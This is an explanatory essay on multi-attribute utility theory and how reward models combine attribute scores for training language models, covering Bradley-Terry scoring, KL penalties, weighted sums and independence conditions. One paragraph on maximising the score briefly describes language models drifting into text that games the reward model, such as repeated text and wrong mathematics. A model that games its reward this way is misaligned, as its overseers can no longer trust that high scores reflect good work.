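# Multi-attribute utility theory and reward models that score language model outputs on several attributes

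## Attribute scores, reward models and multi-attribute utility

A reward model gives a piece of text a numerical score. Developers use these scores to train language models or to pick the best of several outputs. Many reward models score a response on several attributes, meaning measurable properties such as correctness, harmlessness or verbosity. A formula, usually a weighted sum, then combines those scores into a single number.

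Multi-attribute utility theory is the branch of decision analysis that deals with the same operation in human decisions, such as choosing between a job with better pay and one with longer holidays. Its standard text dates from 1976.

### Training on pairwise choices

Reward models are trained on comparisons. An annotator, usually a person but sometimes another language model, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course on training language models from human feedback, gives an easy example in which the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names the scattering of short wavelengths in the atmosphere, and the other offers little more than that it is basically physics. The annotator's pick records an overall preference between the responses, but not the reasons for it.

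To get from picks to scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Each response has a score r, and the probability that a judge picks response A over response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The log-odds that the judge picks A equal A's score minus the other response's score. Equal scores give even odds, a lead of 1 point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 points gives it 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score of 3 means little without another response to the same prompt to compare it with. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation and not a law of nature.

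Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the textbook behind the course, describes the standard construction. Developers take a language model and attach a small linear layer to its internal representation of the last token, which yields one number for each prompt and response. They run the chosen and the rejected response through it and adjust the parameters to lower this loss:

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

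A pair of responses contributes a loss of 0.13 when the model scores the chosen one 2 points higher and 2.13 when it scores it 2 points lower, so training is influenced mostly by the pairs that the model gets wrong. Annotators often also record how much better the chosen response is, but most developers discard that and keep only which response was chosen. Meta used the strength of preference when it trained Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk.

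### Maximising the score

The score then becomes the target of reinforcement learning. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm shifts the language model's probabilities towards responses that score well. Unless something limits this shift, the language model tends to drift into text that scores well but reads badly, because the reward model only approximates what people want. Lambert's *Regularization* lists symptoms including repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematics that can be followed but has wildly incorrect answers.

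The common brake is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Lambert, in *Training Overview*, gives the objective, which in words is:

maximise (average reward) − β × (KL divergence of the new model from the starting model)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when they are identical. It is large when the new model puts a lot of probability on text that the starting model would almost never have produced. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the new model closer to the starting model, even when moving further away would increase the reward.

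This objective has an exact solution, which makes the role of the reward easy to see. At the optimum, the probability of each response is its old probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. For any two responses to one prompt it follows that:

new odds of A against B = old odds × e^((R(A) − R(B))/β)

Here R is whatever final number the developer chose as the reward. Real training runs do not reach this optimum exactly, but they push the model toward it.

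OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT, whose training recipe became the template, used about 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Recipes in 2026 are longer and may include large amounts of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Some developers also train a dozen or so specialist models and distil them into one. Lambert reports that most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still use the KL penalty as of 2026.

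### Several scores for one response

A single reward combines many influences. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the annotator's culture and the interface used for the comparison. If a model trained on that reward starts to write very long answers, a developer can't tell why from the reward alone, but separate scores at least let them look for the cause.

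The most direct way to get attribute scores is to train separate reward models. One group of annotators picks the more helpful of two responses, another picks the less harmful, and each set of picks trains its own Bradley-Terry model. In the survey *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, Paunova (2025) estimates that judgements on separate aspects cost two to three times as much as overall preferences, but does not show the basis for this figure.

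One language model with several outputs takes less compute at run time than several separate models. Its final linear layer produces, for example, five numbers instead of one. Developers can train these outputs by regression on ratings. Annotators score each response on each attribute, for example from 0 to 4, and training reduces the squared error between outputs and ratings. Unlike a pairwise pick, a rating describes one response in isolation. According to Lambert, most developers train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary data.

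The remaining option is to prompt an existing language model to act as a judge, which requires no specially trained reward model. The developer gives the judge a rubric, which is a list of written criteria, often with points attached. The judge checks the response against each criterion and reports which ones it meets. An older style of judge prompt, such as the one Lambert reproduces from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, names helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail but asks for only one verdict, so any trade-off happens inside the judge. With a rubric, the developer has to write down a formula for the trade-off.

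That formula is the aggregation rule, and in its most common form it is:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The r's are the scores on the n attributes and the w's are the weights. Paunova lists alternatives to the weighted sum, namely products of scores, strict orders of priority, and gates that let a safety score override the rest. But the weighted sum is simple, and anyone can see from the weights how much a point on each attribute is worth. The weights are fixed if they are the same for every prompt and every person. Paunova objects that fixed weights presuppose one correct trade-off, while different uses of a model need different ones. The objection is plausible, but the survey doesn't test it.

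### Objectives, value functions and weights

Decision analysts knew this formula long before reward models used it. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the theory in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). They had circulated the manuscript at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria as *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975), so that the institute's applied projects could start using the methods.

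In multi-attribute utility theory, an analyst starts with an objective, something the decision maker wants, and breaks it into narrower ones. This produces an objectives hierarchy, a tree whose branches each end in one or more attributes. For example, an analyst might divide "a good response" into "helpful" and "harmless", and then "helpful" into correctness, completeness and suitable length.

If one option is at least as good as another on every attribute and better on some, it dominates the other, which the decision maker can drop without considering weights. Keeney and Raiffa (1993) point out in *Tradeoffs under Certainty*, a chapter in a later edition of the book, that dominance rarely settles the choice, because often no option is best on every attribute. The decision maker must then decide how much of one objective to give up for a fixed improvement on another.

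The additive answer to that question has the following form:

V = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ is the level of the first attribute, and v₁ is a single-attribute value function, which converts levels into value. Analysts usually scale each function to run from 0 at the worst level under consideration to 1 at the best. The weight w₁ is then the value of moving the first attribute from its worst level to its best, and a weight obtained by asking about that move is called a swing weight.

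The multi-attribute utility formula uses a curve to convert each attribute's score into utility before adding, and the reward formula does not. A developer who adds raw attribute scores assumes that every curve is a straight line, so the step from 0 to 1 on harmlessness counts for exactly as much as the step from 3 to 4.

### Two responses with the same total

A small example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose that annotators score each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and on harmlessness, where 4 is best, and that the developer gives each attribute a weight of 0.5. Someone asks a chatbot how to read the messages on another person's locked phone.

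| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: working instructions | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| B: a flat refusal | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| C: a general account of how phone locks fail, without usable steps | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A and B have opposite strengths but the same total, so the odds formula above implies that ideal training on this reward doesn't change how likely one is relative to the other. If the starting model gave instructions three times as often as it refused, the trained model will too.

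However, a modest change in the weights, which a developer may have picked by hand, can change which behaviour the model ends up with. With 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.6 on harmlessness, A falls to 1.6 and B rises to 2.4. If β is 0.1, that gap of 0.8 multiplies the odds of a refusal relative to instructions by e^8, or about 3,000.

No pair of weights puts response C alone at the top, even though many people might like it best. If the weights sum to 1, C always scores 2. A scores four times the helpfulness weight, and B scores four times the harmlessness weight. At least one of the weights must be 0.5 or more, so either A or B always scores at least 2.

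Using a curve for the value of harmlessness fixes this. Suppose that value rises steeply at first, so that level 2 earns 0.8 of the full value, while the value of helpfulness rises in a straight line, so that level 2 earns 0.5. With equal weights, C now scores 0.65, while A and B stay at 0.5. The weights have not changed, so at least some possible complaints about fixed weights are really about the missing curves.

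### Values for sure things, utilities for gambles

V is a value function, which ranks outcomes when the decision maker knows what each option will bring. Abbas (2018), in *Preference, Value, and Utility*, calls an outcome with no uncertainty a "prospect" and notes that one option may lead to several prospects under uncertainty. The decision maker then has to compare gambles, which requires more than a ranking of the prospects.

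Suppose one chatbot always produces a response that scores 2 on both attributes, while another produces a perfect response (4 and 4) half the time and a useless and harmful one (0 and 0) the other half. On the weighted sum of raw scores, with a weight of one half on each attribute, both average 2. Taking the square root of the sum doesn't change the ranking of individual responses, but the steady chatbot now averages 1.41 and the erratic one 1. Squaring the sum also preserves the ranking, but the averages become 4 and 8, so the erratic chatbot scores higher. All three formulas are equally good value functions for the same person's ranking of responses, but at most one can be that person's utility function, the function whose average ranks gambles correctly (leaving aside changes of zero point or unit).

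The distinction between value and utility functions matters for language models because a trained model assigns probabilities to possible responses, which makes it a gamble over them. A developer who generates ten responses and keeps the one with the highest score uses only the ranking, so a value function is enough. Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so a developer who uses a weighted sum of attribute scores as the reward is treating that sum as a utility function, whether or not anyone has checked that it is one.

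John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that a utility function exists for anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms, including that the preferences are complete and not circular. Lambert, in his lecture on preferences, says that essentially none of these axioms is true of the people who label responses. Their preferences drift during the work, depend on framing and can become circular when the choices are complex. If he is right, no formula represents those preferences exactly, and the useful question about any formula is how large its errors are.

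### Whether fixed weights can describe the trade-off

Even with a curve for each attribute, a sum that uses the same weights for every prompt and every person cannot represent some preferences. A refusal may be worth a great deal when the request concerns someone else's phone and nothing when it concerns a spreadsheet. Two people may disagree, each for good reasons, about whether A or B is better. Someone may also hold that helpfulness should earn no credit once harmlessness is at 0. The question is whether fixed weights can still describe how people trade attributes off, or come close enough to be safe to train on.

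Several kinds of evidence bear on how to combine attribute scores. Theorems give the exact conditions under which an additive formula can represent someone's preferences, and these conditions are all forms of independence between attributes. The documentation of published reward systems lists the attributes and weights developers chose, and sometimes explains how they chose them. Psychologists and decision analysts have run experiments on how people state weights and the errors they make. Some datasets contain both attribute ratings and overall preferences for the same responses, so anyone can test whether one set of weights predicts the preferences. In training experiments, researchers have changed the aggregation rule and measured the effect on the language model.

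## Theorems on when a weighted sum can represent preferences

An additive formula can reproduce a person's choices if and only if those choices show the right kinds of independence between attributes. Without that independence, a developer cannot make the formula fit by tuning its curves and weights.

Preferential independence concerns choices between responses whose attribute levels are known, while utility independence and additive independence concern choices between gambles. Each condition is stronger than the one before it, so preferences that satisfy additive independence also satisfy the other two, but the reverse does not hold.

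### Known responses with three or more attributes

Suppose annotators score responses from 0 to 4 on correctness, completeness and brevity. One annotator chooses between two responses that both score 4 on brevity. The first scores 4 on correctness and 2 on completeness, and the second scores 2 on correctness and 4 on completeness. She then chooses between two responses with the same scores, except that both have 0 on brevity. If her choice changes, her trade-off between correctness and completeness depends on brevity.

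Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, calls a pair of attributes preferentially independent of the rest if preferences between combinations of their levels stay the same wherever the other attributes are fixed. The attributes are mutually preferentially independent if every subset of them is preferentially independent of the others. Smith and Dyer (2021) explain in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* that, with three or more attributes, an additive value function exists if and only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent.

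If a sum represents an annotator's preferences, those preferences pass all these tests. For example, two responses with the same brevity get the same brevity term, which cancels when the annotator compares them. Less obviously, the theorem also guarantees that a suitable sum exists whenever the preferences pass all the tests.

A weighted sum may fail to represent preferences even when more of each attribute is always better. For example, an annotator may always want more correctness, more completeness and more brevity, yet give up correctness for completeness only when the response is short. A weighted sum can't represent her preferences because her trade-off between correctness and completeness depends on brevity. *Multiattribute Utility Theory* (Abdellaoui and Gonzales, 2013) calls the condition on single attributes weak separability and notes that it can't by itself guarantee an additive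 formula.

The theorem also requires that the person be able to compare any two responses and that her preferences not form a cycle. No attribute may be infinitely more important than another. The levels of each attribute must also be fine enough that a change on one attribute can exactly offset a change on another.

The last requirement, that the attributes have fine levels, is hard to meet with a five-level scale. Abdellaoui and Gonzales construct a case where one attribute is continuous, the other has only four levels, and independence holds, but no additive formula fits the preferences. They also mention extensions of the theorem that require fine levels on only a few attributes, but describe them as harder to use in practice.

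A coarse scale can also let a weighted sum represent more kinds of preferences. Suppose someone puts harmlessness strictly first and uses helpfulness only to break ties. No additive formula can represent this preference on continuous scores. On a whole-number scale from 0 to 4, a weight of 5 on harmlessness and 1 on helpfulness can, because one step of harmlessness adds 5 points and helpfulness can add at most 4.

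### The extra condition with two attributes

With only two attributes, helpfulness and harmlessness, preferential independence requires only that the annotator rank levels of helpfulness in the same order at every level of harmlessness, and vice versa. Anyone who always prefers more of both satisfies this condition, so it is too weak to guarantee that a sum can represent the annotator's preferences.

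The missing condition requires trade-offs to be consistent with one another. Suppose responses are scored as (helpfulness, harmlessness), and an annotator is indifferent between (1,2) and (2,1), and also between (2,3) and (3,2). If a sum represents her preferences, the first indifference means that the step from 1 to 2 is worth the same on both attributes, and the second means the same for the step from 2 to 3. The move from 1 to 3 must then be worth the same on both, so she has to be indifferent between (1,3) and (3,1).

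But she may find (3,1) clearly worse because it gives effective help with something harmful. If so, no sum represents her preferences, even though she still wants more of both attributes. Abdellaoui and Gonzales call this requirement the Thomsen condition, and the "corresponding tradeoffs" condition that Smith and Dyer mention serves the same purpose.

### Curves judged one attribute at a time

Even when a sum can represent someone's preferences, a developer still has to find the right curve for each attribute. Smith and Dyer describe a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length in years, and a function of her spending. These preferences satisfy mutual preferential independence, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum that ranks lives in the same order.

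An analyst asks her which quality of life lies halfway in value between 0.2 and 1. She will answer 0.6, because her value rises linearly with quality when everything else is held fixed. But the correct curve for the sum is logarithmic, with a halfway point of 0.447. If the analyst builds curves from answers like this and adds them, the result can rank options wrongly.

A sum of raw scores can fail to represent a reader's preferences even when a sum of transformed scores would represent them. Suppose a reader values a response by its correctness times its relevance, each scored from 1 to 4. A response with scores of 4 and 1 is worth 4 to her, and one with scores of 2 and 3 is worth 6, but the raw scores add up to 5 in both cases. Adding the logarithms of the scores gives the right order, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

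A developer who uses curves judged separately also needs a condition called difference independence. To test it, the developer can ask whether an improvement in correctness from 2 to 4 is as large when relevance is 1 as when relevance is 4. This reader would say it is four times as large when relevance is 4, which violates the condition. A developer who adds ratings from annotators who score each attribute separately also relies on difference independence, because those annotators are in much the same position as the analyst's client.

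Decision analysts often skip this check themselves. Smith and Dyer discuss a model built for the US Air Force that used 134 attributes to compare 43 proposed systems. Its builders said only that they had used "standard decision analysis techniques". Smith, a professor of decision science, admits that he did not appreciate the role of difference independence until he and Dyer argued about it.

### Gambles on one attribute

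Utility independence extends preferential independence to uncertain outcomes. An analyst can test it by offering an annotator a choice between two chatbots with the same harmlessness. The first scores 0 or 4 on helpfulness with equal chances. The second always has the same level of helpfulness, and the annotator says which level would make her indifferent between the two. Abdellaoui and Gonzales recommend repeating the question with the other attribute fixed at three evenly spaced levels, which here means harmlessness scores of 0, 2 and 4. If she gives the same answer each time, allowing for some error, helpfulness is utility independent of harmlessness.

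An annotator who always prefers more helpfulness to less could still fail this test, because her attitude to risk could depend on whether responses are harmful. She might consider the gamble equivalent to a sure helpfulness level of 2 when responses are harmless, but to a sure level of 1 when they are harmful.

If each of two attributes is utility independent of the other, the utility function must be either additive or multiplicative. Keeney shows that the same result holds for three or more attributes if one attribute is utility independent of all the others, and each pair it forms with another attribute is preferentially independent of the rest. For five attributes, that means one check with gambles and four checks of trade-offs.

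The multiplicative form is:

1 + K·u = (1 + K·k₁·u₁)(1 + K·k₂·u₂) … (1 + K·kₙ·uₙ)

Each u on the right is a single-attribute utility that runs from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. The constant k₁ is the utility of a response with the best level on the first attribute and the worst on all the others. The constant K measures how the attributes interact. If the k's add to 1, K is zero and the formula reduces to a weighted sum. Peter Fishburn published results of this kind in the 1960s.

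### The gamble test for additivity

Additive independence is the condition that an additive utility requires, and a simple choice between two chatbots tests it. Each chatbot produces two kinds of response with equal chances:

- The first gives a perfect response (4,4) or a useless and harmful one (0,0).
- The second gives working but harmful instructions (4,0) or a flat refusal (0,4).

Suppose two chatbots each score 4 on helpfulness half the time and 0 the other half, and the same is true of their harmlessness scores. The chatbots differ only in which helpfulness and harmlessness scores occur together. An additive utility function adds a term for helpfulness to a term for harmlessness, so it must give both chatbots the same average utility, whatever its weights and curves. It therefore can't represent the preferences of an annotator who clearly prefers one chatbot to the other.

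Such a preference could be reasonable. Someone might choose the first chatbot because half of its responses are good on every attribute, whereas the second always fails badly on at least one. Someone else might reject the first chatbot because some of its responses are bad on every attribute.

The multiplicative form can represent both people. To find the constants for one annotator, ask what chance of a perfect response, with a (0,0) response otherwise, would be as good to her as a certain (4,0). Suppose she says 30%, and then 40% when the certain response is (0,4). On a scale where (0,0) has utility 0 and (4,4) has utility 1, this means k₁ = 0.3 and k₂ = 0.4. At the best levels every utility equals 1, so:

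1 + K = (1 + 0.3K)(1 + 0.4K) = 1 + 0.7K + 0.12K²

Subtracting 1 + 0.7K from both sides leaves 0.3K = 0.12K². Since the k's don't add up to 1, K isn't zero, and dividing by it gives K = 0.3/0.12 = 2.5. Her utility function is then:

u = 0.3u₁ + 0.4u₂ + 0.3u₁u₂

A developer who insisted on a weighted sum would probably rescale 0.3 and 0.4 to add up to 1, giving weights of about 0.43 and 0.57. The table compares the two formulas.

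| Response or chatbot | Weighted sum | Multiplicative form |
|---|---|---|
| (4,4) | 1 | 1 |
| (4,0) | 0.43 | 0.3 |
| (0,4) | 0.57 | 0.4 |
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| First chatbot: (4,4) or (0,0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second chatbot: (4,0) or (0,4) | 0.5 | 0.35 |

The annotator prefers the first chatbot by a wide margin, and the rescaling erases that preference.

When K is positive, the attributes are complements, meaning that a high level of one makes the other more valuable. In the example, raising helpfulness from 0 to 4 adds 0.3 to utility if harmlessness is 0, and 0.6 if it is 4. When K is negative, the attributes are substitutes. For example, a reader who wants support for a claim may be satisfied with either a source or a derivation and gain little from having both. If she gave the two k's as 0.7 and 0.6, K would be about −0.71 and she would prefer the second kind of chatbot, by 0.65 to 0.5. K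 is positive if the k's add up to less than 1, and between −1 and 0 if they add up to more.

K can also reflect a person's general attitude to risk. The first chatbot is the bigger gamble on overall quality, so an annotator who dislikes such gambles may reject it even if she sees no connection between helpfulness and harmlessness. The test shows that a weighted sum is the wrong utility function for her, but not whether the reason is her attitude to risk or a connection she sees between the two attributes.

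The multiplicative form also changes which response ranks highest for the request about someone else's locked phone. If the single-attribute utilities are linear, the general account that scores 2 on both attributes has a utility of 0.15 + 0.2 + 0.075 = 0.425, compared with 0.4 for the refusal and 0.3 for the working instructions. No weighted sum of the raw scores could rank the general account above both alternatives.

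A sum with curved terms, ln(1 + 0.75u₁) + ln(1 + u₂), also ranks all individual responses in the same order as this annotator's utility function. But because it is a sum, it gives the two chatbots the same average, although she clearly prefers the first. Rankings of individual responses therefore carry no information about K, and a developer who wants to know it has to ask about gambles or find another measure of how strong preferences are.

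### Why training on average reward involves gambles

A trained model is a gamble over responses, because it gives each possible response some probability. Developers who combine several rewards still maximise the average combined reward, as *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes. Questions about gambles are therefore relevant to reward models, even though they may seem artificial because annotators normally compare responses and not chatbots.

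In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) consider a developer's preferences between whole language models. They prove that the average of some reward function represents these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy four axioms. The first three are that the preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. The fourth, usually called independence, is that if model A is better than model B, then a 50/50 random mixture of A and any third model C is better than the same mixture of B and C. This axiom is unrelated to independence between attributes.

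The theorem allows the reward to be any function of the prompt and the response, so accepting all four axioms gives a developer no reason to think that the reward is a weighted sum of attribute scores. For a weighted sum to represent her preferences, they must also satisfy additive independence, and the sum must use her actual utility curve for each attribute.

The assumption is easy to see in some methods. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), a paper on language models that adapt to a user's weights, defines a separate average reward for each objective. Any weighted sum of those averages doesn't depend on which scores occurred in the same response, so it is equal for the two chatbots in the gamble test.

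The problem remains even with many users. Over a million conversations, the first chatbot gives about 500,000 perfect responses and 500,000 that are useless and harmful. The second gives about 500,000 sets of harmful instructions and 500,000 refusals. The totals are almost certain, but a developer can still care a great deal about which chatbot she releases. It may be easier to ask her the question in this form.

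The choice of formula also affects the result of training on a single prompt. With β at 0.1, ideal training on the weighted sum in the table multiplies the odds of a perfect response against a flat refusal by about 73, compared with about 400 for the multiplicative reward. Both formulas score the perfect response highest, but training on the weighted sum leaves much more probability on the refusal.

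Whitfill and Slocum also prove that pairwise picks alone can't identify the best model. Suppose one model is better on a medical question and another is better on a question of style. Two developers could agree on the better response to each prompt but disagree about which model is better overall, because one of them cares more about the medical question. Any training method that uses only their identical picks must choose the same model for both, even though one of them prefers the other model.

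The Bradley-Terry model estimates the size of an improvement from how reliably people choose the improved response. Whitfill and Slocum object that the model would assign the same importance to correcting an obvious spelling mistake as to removing dangerous medical advice, because nearly everyone would choose the corrected response in both cases.

Their remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for an improvement. In one experiment, labellers compared pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough that they could judge each model as a whole. Training on the stated payments favoured the model that the labeller preferred in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for training on picks. The experiment used one adjustable number in place of a neural network, and nobody actually paid. Still, it suggests that people can report how strongly they prefer something, which picks do not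 show.

### When more helpfulness makes a response worse

Some preferences fit neither the additive nor the multiplicative form. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent. Two candidate responses try to comply, so both score 0 on harmlessness. One contains working instructions and scores 4 on helpfulness, and the other is too garbled to use and scores 0. Most people would prefer the garbled one.

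If the question is about a spreadsheet, both responses score 4 on harmlessness, and everyone prefers the formula that works. The preference order of the helpfulness levels therefore reverses between harmlessness 0 and harmlessness 4, so preferential independence fails. Utility independence fails too, because a sure level is a gamble that gives that level with probability 1.

An additive formula would need a single helpfulness curve that is higher at level 4 than at level 0 for the spreadsheet and lower for the nerve agent, which is impossible. In the multiplicative form, raising helpfulness from worst to best adds k₁(1 + K·k₂·u₂) to utility. Since K is always greater than −1 and neither k₂ nor u₂ exceeds 1, this amount is always positive, so harmlessness can change the size of the benefit but can't make it a loss.

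A single number can still describe these preferences. For example, the formula

R = 2 × harmlessness + helpfulness × (harmlessness − 2)

gives the working and garbled spreadsheet answers 16 and 8, and the working and garbled nerve agent instructions −8 and 0. It has an interaction whose direction changes, which the additive and multiplicative forms both exclude.

An additive formula can represent some attributes that can be overdone. If readers like responses of about 200 words best, the formula can include a curve that rises with length up to that point and then falls. Independence fails only if the best length depends on something else, such as how complete the response needs to be. *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* (Abbas, 2010) gives a value function for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich in which more peanut butter is better only up to a point, and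 the best amount depends on the thickness of the jelly.

### Redefining the attributes

Decision analysts usually blame such cases on badly chosen attributes. Keeney (1981), in *Analysis of Preference Dependencies Among Objectives*, recommends finding out why preferences for one objective depend on another, then dividing the attributes into components or replacing them with others that depend on each other less. Smith and Dyer suggest a similar remedy when difference independence fails.

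The problem in the nerve agent example is fairly clearly that people value helpfulness for its consequences. Helpfulness measures how well a response does what the user asked, which has good consequences for most requests and terrible ones for a few. Abbas makes a related distinction between attributes with direct value and those with only indirect value. For instance, a house buyer cares about the total cost, and about the maintenance cost only because it is part of the total.

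A developer could therefore replace helpfulness and harmlessness with two attributes closer to what people care about. One is benefit to the user's legitimate aims, and the other is safety from misuse. The scores might look like this:

| Response | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Legitimate benefit, safety from misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Working nerve agent instructions | 4, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Garbled nerve agent instructions | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
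| Working spreadsheet formula | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Garbled spreadsheet formula | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |

More of each new attribute is now always better. Adding the new scores with equal weights gives 0, 3, 8 and 4, which puts each pair of responses in the right order, so the analysts' reply works on this example.

However, the weights can stay the same for every prompt only because the scores now depend more on the prompt, which makes scoring harder. To rate helpfulness, an annotator previously only had to check whether the response did what the prompt asked. She now has to judge which aims are legitimate and how much a response would help someone with bad aims.

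The new attributes could still fail the gamble test, because redefinition has restored the order of the levels but additive independence requires much more. For example, someone may hold that a response's benefits count for little if it enables a catastrophe, which makes the attributes complements, or for nothing, which is a veto.

The reply risks becoming true by definition. A developer could always replace the attributes with a single one called overall quality, and a weighted sum with one term would then represent anybody's preferences. This would be useless, because scoring overall quality is the original problem. Redefining the attributes helps only if people can score the new ones separately, and reliably enough that the weighted sum's better fit to preferences outweighs any loss of reliability in the ratings.

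A developer can instead keep the old attributes and require independence only within certain groups of prompts. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus, 2013) studies conditional additive independence, in which preferences are additive between two sets of attributes once the levels of some others are fixed. If the developer treats the type of request as an attribute, preferences over helpfulness and harmlessness may be additive within medical questions and within spreadsheet questions. The weights can differ between the two groups, so the developer can use a weighted sum in each but may need different weights.

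### What the theorems leave open

The theorems identify which preferences a formula can represent, but we can't learn from them what anyone's preferences are. The reversal shows that some reasonable preferences have no additive representation. Finding out how many annotators hold such preferences, and how often they matter, requires asking people.

For his doctoral dissertation, Keeney studied the preferences of a nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. She had to balance the share of requested blood that was unavailable against the share that passed its legal time limit before use. She had no formal scientific training, but Keeney was able to check utility independence with her and then construct a utility function that seemed to represent her preferences reasonably well.

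He also reports an earlier study in which Yntema and Klem asked 20 experienced US Air Force pilots about the safety of landings that differed in cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. For each pilot, they fitted a utility function with eight scaling constants, a more general form than the multiplicative one. They compared its predictions with the pilot's own choices between 40 pairs of situations and found the results satisfactory. These cases show that the checks are practical, but a developer can't learn much about preferences for chatbot responses from one nurse and 20 pilots.

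People also make errors when they answer questions about gambles. Abdellaoui and Gonzales report that the curves people give depend systematically on the probabilities in the questions, which shouldn't happen if they maximise expected utility. In the gamble test, an annotator who gives too much weight to the worse outcome may reject the first chatbot even if her utility is additive. A single failed test is therefore weak evidence against additivity, so it makes sense to repeat the question with different levels and probabilities.

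Exact independence may not be necessary. Keeney remarks that an additive or multiplicative function can be a good approximation when the independence conditions don't quite hold, and his 1971 paper *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* also discusses this use. If K is close to zero, a weighted sum will make only small mistakes. But it makes a large one in the nerve agent example, because it rewards the model for improving the instructions. Keeney also suggests using different functions in different regions of the attributes, which here could mean one formula for harmless responses and another for harmful ones.

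## What the scale of a reward score allows when scores are added

The theorems take attribute levels, such as a harmlessness of 4, as given. Scores that a reward model learns from pairwise comparisons have a zero point and a unit that nobody chose, and both can affect the result when a developer combines two attributes.

### The zero point and the unit

Annotators' choices between responses determine Bradley-Terry scores only up to an added constant. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that this constant can be different for every prompt. Annotators never compare an answer to a tax question with an answer to a question about poison, so a reward model could add 10 points to the score of every answer to the tax question and fit their choices equally well.

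The constant in a weighted sum doesn't affect ideal training, because it adds the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt, and ideal training depends only on the differences between those scores. Whitfill and Slocum prove more generally that two rewards represent the same preferences between language models if and only if one equals the other multiplied by a positive number, the same for all prompts, plus a constant that may differ between prompts.

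However, only the total reward can be multiplied freely. Doubling the harmlessness scores alone has the same effect as doubling the weight on harmlessness, and the size of those scores depends on how consistently annotators agree.

Suppose careful annotators pick the less harmful of two responses 95% of the time, which gives a gap of 2.94 points between the responses' harmlessness scores. The developer then hires a faster team that answers at random one time in five. This team picks the less harmful response 86% of the time, so the gap shrinks to 1.82 points. Harmlessness now counts for 38% less when the developer adds up the scores for this pair, even though nobody cares any less about harm.

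Raising the weight on harmlessness can't fully correct this. On a pair where the careful annotators agreed only 60% of the time, the same random answers shrink the gap by about 20%, so a weight that restores the first pair's gap makes the second pair's gap too large.

### Agreement is different from importance

Even when annotators are perfectly attentive, adding the scores trades their agreement on one attribute against their agreement on another. Suppose someone asks how much fever medicine to give a child. Response A has a clean layout but recommends too high a dose, while response B has a messy layout but the right dose. Almost everyone notices the layout, so 98% of annotators pick A as clearer. The dosing error takes some knowledge to spot, so only 70% pick B as safer.

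In log-odds, A leads by 3.89 on clarity and B leads by 0.85 on safety. With equal weights, the reward model scores A, the response with the overdose, about 3 points higher. The developer could fix this case by making the weight on safety at least 4.6 times the weight on clarity. But suppose that on another prompt one response has a pointless disclaimer, and 98% of annotators pick it as safer. Under the new weight, that disclaimer adds as much to the total score as a lead of almost 18 points on clarity. No fixed weight can convert how widely annotators agree about a difference into how much the difference matters when the relationship between the two varies from pair to pair.

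Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers their question about payment for about 25,000 pairs of responses. Replacing a spreadsheet error message with a proper answer about data structures received a high value, 6.34 on their scale, and a more formal definition of the nuclear family received a low one, 0.13. A model trained on these payments predicted held-out payments with 56% less squared error than one trained on which response labellers picked, but this comparison favours the first model because only its training data included the payment scale.

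The breakdown by type of difference is more informative. On held-out pairs that differed mainly in style, the model trained on picks scored the preferred response higher 66.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the model trained on payments. On pairs that differed in substance, the model trained on payments did better, at 47.2% compared with 44.8%. The second gap is small, and a language model classified which pairs differed in substance. Still, one would expect this pattern if people give too much weight to easily seen differences when they pick a response.

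Asking annotators for more detailed labels on overall comparisons doesn't necessarily reveal the attribute scores either. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let an expert call two options incomparable when each is better on some objective. Their extension of the Bradley-Terry model predicts the labels from the sum of the differences between the two options on all objectives and the spread of those differences.

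With three objectives, the differences (2, −1, −1) and (1, 1, −2) have the same sum and spread, so the model predicts the same labels for both. An equally weighted sum also gives both a total of 0. But if the first objective has twice the weight of the others, the totals are 2 and 1. A developer who wants unequal weights therefore needs information that these labels don't contain.

### The chance that a response is good on every attribute

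Wang and colleagues derive an aggregation rule from an explicit goal, which is that a response should be good on every attribute. They call a response good on an attribute if a judge would prefer it, on that attribute, to a chosen reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is:

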